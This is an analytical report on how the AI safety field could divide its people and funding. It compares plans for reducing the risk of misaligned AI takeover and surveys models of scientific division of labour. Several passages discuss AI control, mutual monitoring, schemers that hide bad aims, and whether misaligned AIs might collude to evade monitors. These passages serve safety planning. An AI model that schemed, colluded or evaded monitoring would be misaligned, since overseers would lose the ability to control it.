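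The idea addresses the weak fourth premise, since somebody would be responsible for filling the gap once people could see it. Berger praises it and describes colleagues at Coefficient Giving who already work this way. But Berger thinks such dedicated ownership competes with getting the most from the next dollar in the short run.

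## Published plans and the division of work each implies

A general manager for enforcement is useful only if governments may one day have rules to enforce. Published plans differ on how likely such rules are, and on what safety workers should do if there are never any. Most don't specify how many people should work on each problem, but each plan relies on particular tasks. Comparing those tasks with current work shows which areas would have to grow.

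### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible futures by political will, from a strong international agreement (Plan A) to almost no effort (Plan E). Each plan is advice for a particular level of political will, so nobody can choose Plan A just because it is the safest.

Greenblatt also estimated how likely each situation is and how likely misaligned AI would be to take over if it occurred. The last column multiplies the two probabilities, as Charbel Raphael, the head of CeSIA, did in a comment.

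| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Probability | Takeover risk | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead over rivals on safety | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | A small team inside a company that shows little interest | Very little | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
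| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | | | 100% | | 38.15% |

In symbols, if *p* is the probability of a situation and *r* is the takeover risk in it, then

overall risk = *p*_A × *r*_A + *p*_B × *r*_B + … + *p*_E × *r*_E = 38.15%

Plan D alone supplies 53% of the total and Plan E another 29%.

Suppose campaigners persuade some company leaders to take the danger more seriously, which moves five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C. Overall risk then falls by 0.05 × (45% − 20%), or 1.25 points, to 36.9%. Suppose instead that the small team in Plan D finds better methods and cuts the risk there by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%. Overall risk then falls by 0.45 × 4.5%, or about 2.03 points, to 36.1%. To reduce risk by as much, the campaigners would have to move 8.1 points from Plan D to Plan C.

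The same arithmetic gives the value of other changes.

| Change | Fall in overall risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Moving five points from B to A | 0.30 |
| Cutting the risk under C by a tenth | 0.50 |
| Moving five points from D to C | 1.25 |
| Moving five points from E to D | 1.50 |
| Moving five points from D to A | 1.90 |
| Cutting the risk under D by a tenth | 2.03 |
| Moving five points up at every step from E to A | 3.40 |

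The last row models a broad rise in political will better than any single step does. If everyone becomes a little more willing to act, some probability moves from E to D, some from D to C, and so on up the list. The three middle plans gain as much as they lose, so the net effect is to move five points of probability from E to A. Technical progress can also help under more than one plan, though to a lesser extent. A control method that cut the risk under both C and D by a tenth would lower overall risk by about 2.5 points.

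These figures also leave out how many people each change would take. If 20 people could move five points from D to C in a year, while cutting the risk under D by a tenth took 200 people, the campaign would achieve about six times as much per person. Both staffing figures are invented, and there are no published estimates to use instead.

Greenblatt concludes that people should work mainly on improving Plans C and D. Together these plans have a 70% probability and account for about two-thirds of the overall risk, and in both of them someone inside a leading company is trying to reduce the danger. Under Plan E, there would be hardly anyone to use a better method, so Greenblatt would put the effort there into raising political will. This advice is reasonable for a researcher who can improve methods but has no influence over governments. For someone who has that influence, how much the 5% chance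 of Plan A could rise matters more than its current level.

### What Plans C and D ask of researchers

Under Plan D, the safety team has only a small share of the company's computing power. It tries to get as much safety research as possible from the company's own AI systems and to prepare for a handoff, when people leave most further AI development and safety work to AIs. Under Plan C, the company uses a lead of several months for the same purpose, and the handoff may still be rushed and untidy.

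This makes a person's employer as important as their problem area. A control researcher at the leading company can install a safeguard before the handoff, but an equally good researcher at a university can help only if the company learns of the method and has staff free to use it. Greenblatt therefore stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. A plan that counted only how many people worked on control would leave out where they worked.

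Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project have also written a rough alignment roadmap, mostly for a company in Plan C. It divides the effort into six kinds of work:

- control
- building and studying AI systems that resemble schemers, meaning systems that hide bad aims until they can act on them
- getting better safety work out of AIs and making them fit for a handoff
- other research, including interpretability
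- buying time, for example through verification technology and policy work
- evaluating and demonstrating what AI can do

Defences against biological and cyber attacks get less attention, because a company with only a few months must soon hand over to AIs anyway.

This division is very different from the current one. Interpretability is now one of the largest areas by both staff and papers, but in this plan it is one item in a miscellaneous group. The study of schemers gets its own category, although Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect such work. Greenblatt tentatively expects half the value in that category to come from studying AIs that start scheming without being directly trained to, a third from studying looser analogies, and a sixth from studying AIs that researchers train to act like schemers.

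### How firm are the numbers?

Raphael doubts the estimate of a 13% takeover risk for Plan B, because Chinese companies may be close behind. If the US government held its own companies back for one to three years, China might catch up before anyone had made much use of the time. Greenblatt answered briefly that the United States might sabotage Chinese AI companies.

Raphael then asked the AI model Claude for a better figure and got about 27%, with a range of 15% to 45%. This is weak evidence, because asking for a probability "more accurate than 13%" invited a different answer. The objection still matters for the division of work, because with a risk of 27% under Plan B, moving five points from B to A would lower overall risk by 1 point instead of 0.3. Work on an agreement that includes China becomes more valuable the less a country can achieve by slowing down alone.

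### AI 2040's ten-year delay

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes such an agreement in detail. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but the agreement delays it to 2040.

The project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained the plan in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The agreement rests on four principles:

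- Buy time by banning intelligence explosions, in which AIs take over AI research and make progress much faster.
- Publish what happens in the data centres that train leading models, while keeping customers' conversations private.
- Let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.
- Make progress reversible, so that a country that leaves the agreement cannot race ahead with the computing power built under it.

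As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. From the early 2030s they raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs roughly as good as the best human experts and use huge numbers of them to work on alignment. The pause can last until alignment is solved.

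The scenario also sketches other options for a US president. Their letters resemble Greenblatt's but stand for government policies. Under its Plan D, companies race as they do now. Plan C adds rules mild enough to keep the United States ahead of China, and Plan B adds efforts to hold China back, possibly including sabotage. Plan S shuts down frontier development.

The writers put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. That is about twice Greenblatt's 7%, although "total catastrophe" may cover more than an AI takeover. If the risk under Greenblatt's Plan A is 15%, shifting five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers overall risk by 1.5 points instead of 1.9. That is still a larger reduction than shifting them to Plan C would bring.

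### The work that AI 2040 would create

Verification would need many more people than now work on it. Each government must be able to tell whether the other's data centres are running finished models for customers or training forbidden ones. The day after the scenario appeared, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) called for equipment that restricts existing chips to running finished models, auditing tools that protect privacy, and reliable lie detectors.

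80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars. Verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments could easily afford this, but it is a lot for charities compared with the roughly $1.85 billion expected for the whole field in 2026. Philanthropists could pay for prototypes, but governments or companies would have to pay for the full system.

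The people who could build verification technology have only begun to organise. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (2026) reports on a workshop lasting several days that gathered about 40 of them from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits. If all 40 worked on verification full-time, which is unlikely, they would equal less than 4% of the 1,093 active staff on McAleese's two lists. The appeal also calls for founders, salespeople who can deal with large businesses, veterans of arms-control inspections, diplomats, and people who know China's AI industry. Few of these people would come from a programme that trains machine-learning researchers.

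Enforcement starts with finding hidden projects. Astral Codex Ten gives the team's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Much then depends on how much progress hidden projects could make with the other 1.5%. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power for research would slow an intelligence explosion by a factor of about six, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8. It wants more research on this figure because every proposal to slow AI by limiting chips depends on it.

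In a discussion under Mowshowitz's review, a member of the team put the chance that a hidden project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken by then at more like 50%. If these guesses are roughly right, keeping governments in the agreement needs at least as much attention as catching cheats. The project's list of further work includes a closer study of how often past agreements decayed, but most of its suggestions on verification concern equipment.

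Chip engineers, military planners and treaty lawyers would also have to design the penalty for leaving the agreement. In the scenario, this penalty is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the agreement. Each rival might hold a switch that disables the other's chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where an attack need not start a world war.

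National regulators would also have work to do, since each country supervises its own companies. The AI Futures Project admits it has no precise rule for when an AI's persuasion becomes too powerful, no natural way to measure and cap robots, and no settled position on AI weapons. If the two countries ban such weapons, one may build them in secret, and if they allow them, an arms race may follow. The project also says it lacks expertise in politics and economics and would welcome better models from people who have it.

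On the technical side, companies first build strong systems of control, in which independently trained AIs monitor one another and teams of attackers keep testing the defences. Researchers then turn to alignment, using interpretability, better data and redesigned training to make expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, even if not yet in every possible situation. Those AIs do most of the remaining alignment research, and their final task is to design systems whose safety people can understand or even prove.

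Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research, but a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. The plan therefore needs human alignment researchers mainly to make the first generation of AI researchers trustworthy. It could need a smaller share of the people in the field to work on alignment than a plan in which humans must solve the whole problem themselves.

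Some of the work can begin before any agreement. Kokotajlo suggests that policy people pursue chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers, more AI expertise in government, and limits on how companies use their computing power, such as a rule that 80% must serve customers and only 20% may go to research. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. This change in Kokotajlo's view moves the first few years of work from diplomacy towards domestic law.

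### Criticisms of AI 2040

The most common complaint about the plan concerns politics. A July 2026 article in Semafor, a news site, compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put aside self-interest. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the team had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped more politically skilled people would turn the plan into something inspiring.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan assumes America and China each have both China's power to direct industry and America's openness to auditors, although neither does. Outside evaluators can tell a regulator what a company is doing, but they can't supply the legal authority to stop it, or the courts and procedures to settle the dispute. If Friedman is right, better monitoring equipment would leave much of the enforcement problem unsolved,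 and the plan would also need people to draft statutes, set up agencies and design appeals.

International decisions have a similar gap. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points to an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president phones Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban. The critic argues that a treaty should provide a procedure for such disputes, especially when each side can wreck part of the other's economy if talks fail.

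Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better one, and thought even loose bargaining with full information would improve on the present. Such bargaining may lead to a better result, but that does not answer the critic's point that governments may refuse to sign without clear rules. People who know how trade disputes or arms-control commissions work could help here, but the field has recruited few of them.

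The critic also doubts that China would see any need for the agreement. The American lead in AI models was perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. Kokotajlo conceded that China's main reason to sign would weaken if it caught up, but argued that America would then have more reason to want a deal.

Tom Davidson raises a different objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, about what happens if the agreement fails late. He compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood, because the agreement holds back software but lets companies keep building data centres. If it collapsed in the late 2030s, an intelligence explosion could run much faster than it would have in 2030. Davidson adds that companies must publish new algorithms even if the signatories then ban them, so a cheat could use all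 the banned methods at once.

The AI Futures Project would deal with the first problem by destroying the new data centres, but that can't make people forget the algorithms. It also wants someone to work out a version of the plan that mainly limits computing power instead of algorithms. It thinks this version would be easier to enforce. More people would need to work on chip factories and supply chains, and fewer would be needed to judge which research methods are too dangerous.

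Full publication of research may be unattainable. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls it "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. Auditors would then need many more staff, because they would have to do the checking that anyone could do if companies published everything.

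Some people reject the plan's order of technical work. One reader in the discussion of Mowshowitz's review argued that nobody could control millions of AIs with the abilities of great scientists, whatever the rules. If so, it is a mistake to rely on control while those AIs solve alignment, and humans must solve much more of it beforehand. Another reader replied that the AIs would come from many companies and watch one another, so no single trick should fool them all. They disagree about whether misaligned AIs from different companies would work together, which researchers can partly test on current models.

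People who share the reader's fear tend to prefer Plan S, a shutdown. The AI Futures Project takes this proposal seriously and says it "might even be better than Plan A". The group worries mainly that a halt would eventually break down after little had been achieved.

### Plans that start with a halt

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti and colleagues, begins with a halt of that kind. In the first phase, governments forbid the development of superintelligence for 20 years. They also forbid AI that can improve itself or break out of its environment, and require licenses for training large models. In the second phase, they build international institutions stable enough to keep the ban in place. People develop more powerful AI only in the third phase, using a mature science that lets them predict and control what it will do.

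For the near future, this plan would move effort from technical research into legislation, diplomacy and monitoring. Its third phase still depends on alignment, but researchers would have two decades to work on it. That would favour slow, fundamental research over methods that companies can apply to next year's model. If the ban never comes, a field that had divided its work this way would have neglected the quick methods that Plans C and D need.

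The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with extinction from AI, has a similar goal. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compare four scenarios:

- Governments build an "off switch" and later use it to halt dangerous development.
- The United States runs a national project to reach powerful AI first.
- Governments leave the companies lightly regulated.
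- Countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

They favour the first. The "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development around the world, such as knowing where the chips are and being able to shut them down. Governments could build it before agreeing that a halt was necessary. This gives MIRI's proposal an advantage over a simple call for a ban, because much of the preparation would also be useful under AI 2040. Both plans need people who can locate chips, monitor data centres and write inspection rules.

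### Company programmes

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for the work a developer can do itself. It distinguishes four sources of severe harm: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks from the interaction of many people and systems. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, it recommends finding out which models have dangerous capabilities, then securing those models and restricting access to them.

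The paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first, which this report calls alignment, is to train the model to behave well, using AI assistance to supervise work that people can't easily judge. The second, which it calls control, is to use monitoring and restricted permissions to limit the damage in case that fails. The paper favours methods that fit current ways of building AI, because powerful systems may arrive soon.

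A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a plan called "Bumpers", which depends on detecting misalignment. The writer thinks that fully understanding AI systems could easily take many years, and that commercial competition and weak regulation mean the field can't count on having that much time. But the writer also thinks researchers can probably detect an early general AI that is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm. These views would justify more work on evaluating and auditing models, and less on theories that would take many years to complete.

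Neither company plan includes much about how to make a careless rival do the same. DeepMind's paper deliberately excludes structural risks, so the omission isn't evidence that governance deserves fewer people. But someone who used the paper as a plan for the whole field would leave out nearly everything Riggs complained about.

### Starting from the end state

In *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory* (2024), Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of the research group Convergence Analysis argue that planners should first describe the outcome they want. A theory of victory describes an end state in which the risk counts as dealt with, and how that state would come about. The paper discusses three such theories: a lasting moratorium on advanced AI, an "AI Leviathan", and defensive acceleration. The Leviathan is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that can stop dangerous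 projects. In defensive acceleration, many people use well-controlled AI to protect society faster than others can threaten it.

Each end state needs different work to last. A moratorium needs inspectors for as long as it continues. A Leviathan needs extremely reliable alignment, because one failure could be final, and a way to stop its controllers from abusing it. Defensive acceleration needs resilience and widely adopted safeguards, since one undefended target may be enough for an attacker. A planner who can't say which of these would count as success can't tell whether a large share of effort for enforcement is permanent or temporary.

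AI 2040 combines several approaches. It begins with limits on development, moves to heavy spending on defence during the 2030s, and finally gives trusted AIs control over matters such as nuclear weapons. The division of work would therefore shift from chip tracking and diplomacy to control and resilience, and later to alignment.

### The implied allocations

None of these plans states how the whole field should divide its people or money, so the table's entries are inferences from the tasks each plan describes. "More" means an area's share of human effort would have to rise from its 2026 level, and "less" means it could fall. Verification counts as enforcement. A dash marks an area outside the plan's scope. Greenblatt's Plan A has no separate row because AI 2040 is a detailed version of it, and post-deployment research has no column because none of the plans gives it a large role.

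| Plan | Alignment | Control | Evaluation | AI governance | Enforcement | Deployment problem | Societal resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B (US government acts) | Same | More | Less | More | More | Same | Same |
| Plan C (leading company acts) | More | More | Same | Less | Same | Less | Less |
| Plan D (small internal team) | More | More | Same | Less | Same | Less | Less |
| Plan E (almost no effort) | Less | Less | Same | More | Same | More | Same |
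| AI 2040 | Less at first, more later | More | Same | More | More | More | More |
| *A Narrow Path* | Less at first, more later | Less | Same | More | More | Less | Same |
| MIRI's "off switch" | Less | Less | Same | More | More | Less | Same |
| Google DeepMind's approach | More | More | More | – | – | – | – |
| "Bumpers" | Same | Same | More | – | – | – | – |

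## Mathematical models of dividing researchers between problems

The published plans suggest which areas should grow, but not by how much. To turn "more enforcement" into a percentage, a planner has to assume how progress in each area depends on the number of people working on it.

### When a third is the right share

A common assumption is that each doubling of effort in an area brings the same gain, however large the area already is. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, expected this pattern in any area made up of many separate problems.

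Suppose an area has ten problems that take about a month each, ten that take a year and ten that take a decade, and the harder problems are on average worth no more than the easier ones. The three groups take ten months, ten years and a century of work, respectively. Each group needs roughly ten times as much work as the one before but brings no more benefit.

Returns can be roughly logarithmic even when people do not choose their problems well. Cotton-Barratt compared people who know the value and difficulty of every problem with people who know neither and work on all of them at once. Returns were roughly logarithmic for both groups, although they fell a little more slowly for the second. Drug research provides some real-world evidence of logarithmic returns. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly constant while research spending has grown exponentially,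 as logarithmic returns would predict, though there may be other reasons.

With logarithmic returns, the total value of the work is

value = *w*₁ ln(*r*₁) + *w*₂ ln(*r*₂) + …

where *r* is the number of people in an area and *w* is its weight, which measures how much a doubling of effort there is worth. The marginal value of one more person is then *w*/*r*. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives the same result for money: the more an area already has, the less the next dollar adds. If the marginal value is higher in one area than in another, moving someone to the first area raises the total. At the best split, no such move helps, so

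*w*₁/*r*₁ = *w*₂/*r*₂ = …

Each area's share of the people should therefore equal its share of the total weight. Riggs's 33% for enforcement and the deployment problem is right only if they have a third of the total weight, which means that doubling the work on them would be worth half as much as doubling all other AI safety work. For 5% to be right, doubling the work on them would have to be worth a nineteenth as much as doubling the rest.

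If a problem area should have a third of the researchers but has only 5%, the next researcher does 9.5 times as much good there as elsewhere. The field then achieves only as much as a well-divided field two-thirds its size.

The law is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites a count of first-rate contributors in which growth was logarithmic in mature fields but followed the square root of effort in young ones. With square-root returns, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. An area with half the combined weight of all other areas should then get 20% of the people instead of 33%. The law also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, as a full solution to alignment might be.

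### When one area's success depends on another's

The formula adds up the areas as if each contributed separately. Suppose instead that 100 people are split between two areas, and that an area with *n* people has an *n*/(*n* + 20) chance of success. An area with 20 people then has a 50% chance, and one with 80 people has an 80% chance.

| Split between the two areas | Chance of success if both are needed | Chance of success if either is enough |
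|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0% | 83% |
| 95 / 5 | 17% | 86% |
| 80 / 20 | 40% | 90% |
| 67 / 33 | 48% | 91% |
| 50 / 50 | 51% | 92% |

If the areas are complements, changing a 95/5 split to an even one triples the chance of success. If they are substitutes, the same change adds only six percentage points. A lopsided split therefore lowers the chance of success much more when the areas are complements. But even with substitutes, reducing the chance of failure from 14% to 8% can matter a great deal when failure means a catastrophe.

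In another version of the model, the second area is easier, and five people are enough for an even chance of success there. If both areas must succeed, the best split is about 65 people in the harder area and 35 in the easier one, because the easier area soon has enough people. If success in either area is enough, the best split is about 42 in the harder area and 58 in the easier one, because the easier area is more likely to succeed. So whether enforcement should get more than half of the people depends on whether it is easier or harder than alignment, and on whether the field needs both to succeed.

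Real problem areas include both complements and substitutes. A safety method and its adoption are complements, because a method protects nobody unless it is used. Alignment and control are partly substitutes, because good control may limit the damage if alignment fails. But each is a weaker backup for the other than the table suggests, because very fast AI progress could make both fail at once.

### Choosing without a planner

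A planner using these formulas would need to know every area's weight, how quickly its returns fall, and how it depends on the others. Polanyi thought no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science well.

Besides the jigsaw puzzle, Polanyi used the example of people shelling peas, who would shell just as many if they worked in separate rooms. But isolated scientists would soon run out of worthwhile problems, because new problems come from other people's results. Nobody knows in advance what scientists will discover, so he wanted whoever could best judge each step to choose it.

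His advice to move subsidies away from areas of low scientific merit is a version of the rule of equal marginal value. If journals in one branch of science accept weaker papers than journals in another, too much effort is going into the first branch.

Polanyi also argued that nobody can foresee which research will prove useful. In January 1945 a BBC panel show asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. This is a good reason not to direct basic research, but it applies less to a tool for counting chips in a data centre, because its builders already have a use in mind.

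Polanyi also assumes that scientists who each make the best contribution they can will together produce the best result for science. That can be false even if they are all clever, honest and well informed.

### Prize-seekers and truth-seekers

*The Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), gives an example in which chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Each chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they still have not found the structure.

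Kitcher's simplest formula for a method's chance of success with *n* people is

*p*(*n*) = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the highest chance that any number of people could reach, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. If at most one of the two methods can succeed, the best number of people out of *N* to put on the first method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.05, and the two methods have maximum chances of success of 50% and 30%. If everyone uses the first method, the chance of finding the structure is about 50%. The best split puts 55 chemists on the first method and 45 on the second, which raises the chance to 74%.

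Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to get it. With all 100 on the first method, each has about a 0.5% chance of the prize. The first person to switch would have a 1.5% chance, because nobody else would be using the second method. People keep switching until 66 use the first method and 34 the second, when nobody can improve their chance by switching. The chance of finding the structure is then 73%, almost as high as a perfect planner could make it.

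The prize works less well if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher models this with a second formula, in which progress is slow at first, then speeds up, then levels off. If the second method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, one person who switches to it has only about a 0.1% chance of the prize and is better off staying. If ten people switch together, each has almost a 0.8% chance, and others have a reason to follow. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

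Enforcement probably has this problem, since a lone inspector without engineers, lawyers or a government's backing can achieve very little. A funder could get the area past the difficult stage by paying for a founding team, without directing anyone else. This is a better argument for the active grantmaking that Coefficient Giving describes than for a plan for the whole field.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, made a similar case for giving credit only to the first person to make a discovery. This custom divides researchers efficiently when a second success adds little, as when a second team works out the same molecule's structure. It suits the search for a safety method fairly well, but not the deployment problem. Getting the tenth company to adopt a safeguard may matter as much as getting the first to, but it earns little scientific credit.

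In real races, losers also get more credit than the rule suggests. Stein (2021) found that teams beaten to a discovery received 20% fewer citations than the winners, but were only 2.5% less likely to publish. Joining a crowded race is therefore less risky, and researchers have less reason to leave it for a neglected problem.

Prizes also have to match the importance of the work. Suppose alignment and enforcement are equally promising, each has enough people to come close to its full potential, and a success in alignment earns 19 times as much credit. Researchers seeking credit will then split about 95 to 5, even if both areas are equally important. If this is why so few people work on enforcement, funders could raise the reward for it instead of assigning people to it, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund hopes to do with its prize for starting inspections.

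A larger reward won't help researchers switch if they lack the skills. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues that institutions, as well as self-interest, shape the division. Viola also argues that it is important to plan training and recruitment carefully, because scientists are hard to move between methods.

### Simulated scientists on a landscape

Kitcher's chemists know how likely each method is to succeed, which real researchers seldom do. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, built a computer simulation in which scientists must find out by exploring. A summary of their project, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions in the models of Kitcher and Strevens qualitatively changes how the models behave.

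The simulated landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stands for one way of approaching a topic, including its questions, instruments and background theories. The height of the square stands for the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills. The simulated scientists see only the squares around them or those they have visited, and each follows one of three rules:

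- Controls ignore everyone else and try to climb.
- Followers prefer squares that others have already visited.
- Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

Mavericks did far better than the others. Four hundred of them explored 90% of the squares on the hills, while 400 followers explored 17%. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the share explored to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the mavericks had helped followers who were stuck. Since being a maverick probably takes a lot of resources in real life, they suggested that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

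*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) then found errors in the code, and correcting them made the results look very different. Followers accepted equally good squares when they should have accepted only better ones. On flat ground, a follower therefore took one step, went back to the square it had already visited, and moved between the two forever. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time.

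| Group of ten | Found both peaks, original | Average steps, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |

The code for mavericks had no such error. Their score was probably lower because the scientists began in clusters instead of being scattered across the grid.

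In the corrected simulation, mavericks also no longer helped followers explore more. 100 followers explored 23% of the hills on their own and 21% after 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group did better only because of the mavericks' own discoveries.

Alexander and colleagues point out that people can work on different things even when they choose them for the same reasons. They simulated identical scientists who steered away from their nearest neighbours and occasionally guessed the way to a peak. A hundred of these scientists typically found both peaks in 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks. So a field may need people to spread out without needing a separate group of mavericks.

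They also tested landscapes on which one belief affects the value of others. Each simulated scientist held up to 96 beliefs and kept any change that improved the whole set. In some runs, everyone copied a change that had helped a colleague. When similar sets of beliefs had similar values, copying could cut the average search from 989 steps to 215. When the values were random, copying made almost no difference to the final result, because a change that helped one scientist could hurt another with different beliefs.

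AI safety probably includes both kinds of problem. Companies with similar models may be able to copy each other's filters easily, whereas an inspection procedure that works in one country may fail under another's laws. Nobody has surveyed these problems well enough to say which kind is more common.

The idea behind the original simulation may still be right. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) attributed its results to implausible modelling choices and built an alternative in which explorers and followers benefit from dividing the work, with some qualification. But a funder cannot use a result that depends this much on the details of the model to decide how many mavericks to support.

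### When news travels too fast

Polanyi wanted scientists to see each other's results immediately. Kevin Zollman's simulations suggest that this can make a community less likely to find the truth.

Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows this yet. In a trial of ten patients, there is a 17% chance that the new treatment cures four or fewer and looks worse than the old one. If every doctor hears the result and returns to the old treatment, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If three groups each run such a trial before hearing from the others, the chance that all three are misled is about 0.5%.

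Zollman's simulated scientists face this kind of choice repeatedly. They test whichever option currently looks better and learn from their own results and those of connected colleagues. Zollman (2007) found that, in some contexts, a community is more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, but that it also takes longer to reach the right answer.

His 2010 paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, explains that disagreement should last long enough to keep people from dropping a good theory too early, but not so long that they never agree. In the passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, a community can achieve this by limiting information or by having members who start with extreme opinions. Doing both is worse than doing either alone, because disagreement then lasts too long.

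Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested how general this is in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of conditions, when the problem is especially hard to learn about because there are few researchers, their experiments are small, or the options are very similar. In the example above, the better treatment would look worse in less than 2% of trials if each trial had 100 patients, so there would be little reason to keep the groups apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor are more confident in the broader finding that temporary diversity helps.

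Some parts of AI safety could meet these conditions. They have few researchers, and experiments on today's models are only weak evidence about much more powerful ones. Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey also predicted each other's ratings well, which suggests that the community is closely connected. An agreed public ranking of research agendas would give everyone another reason to follow the same early results. Secrecy would be a poor remedy for this drawback of planning, because researchers also need to hear about dangers and useful methods. Funders could instead promise a few rival teams several years of support, so that they can continue after reading about a disappointing result.

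### Central funding and grants by lottery

In the models described so far, scientists don't have to apply for funding. Shahar Avin added a central funder to a landscape model in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration*. When the landscape was large, funding schemes that chose some projects at random did significantly better than peer review. Reviewers can best judge proposals that resemble work they already know, so they tend to favor familiar research, whereas a lottery directs some scientists to less familiar areas. This advantage may disappear on small landscapes because there is less unexplored ground.

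Valdivia (2021), in *A Lottery for the Republic of Science*, adds that a team's chances of winning a grant depend on merit but also on its prestige, its employer and its earlier awards. A lottery among proposals that pass a basic check would reduce the effect of the other three.

The argument is relevant to a field where one funder supplied 72% of the recorded money in 2025. If Coefficient Giving used a lottery for a tenth of what it expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, it would have about $100 million for projects its staff might otherwise overlook. But a lottery makes sense only if a bad project does little damage, so it would be a reckless way to choose who drafts a law or negotiates with a government.

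### Where AI safety differs from the models

These models mostly describe communities that can keep searching until they succeed. AI safety may have a deadline, and Kitcher offers a way to see how that changes the best division. He imagines two rival theories, of which exactly one is true. The first has probability *q*₁ of being true and the second has *q*₂. If everyone works on one theory, the community gains *u*₁ if it is the true one and loses *u*₁ if it is not. If people divide their effort and settle the question later, they gain a smaller amount, *u*₂. In the simplest case, dividing is better if

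*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

where *p* is the chance that the true theory overcomes its remaining problems when enough people work on it.

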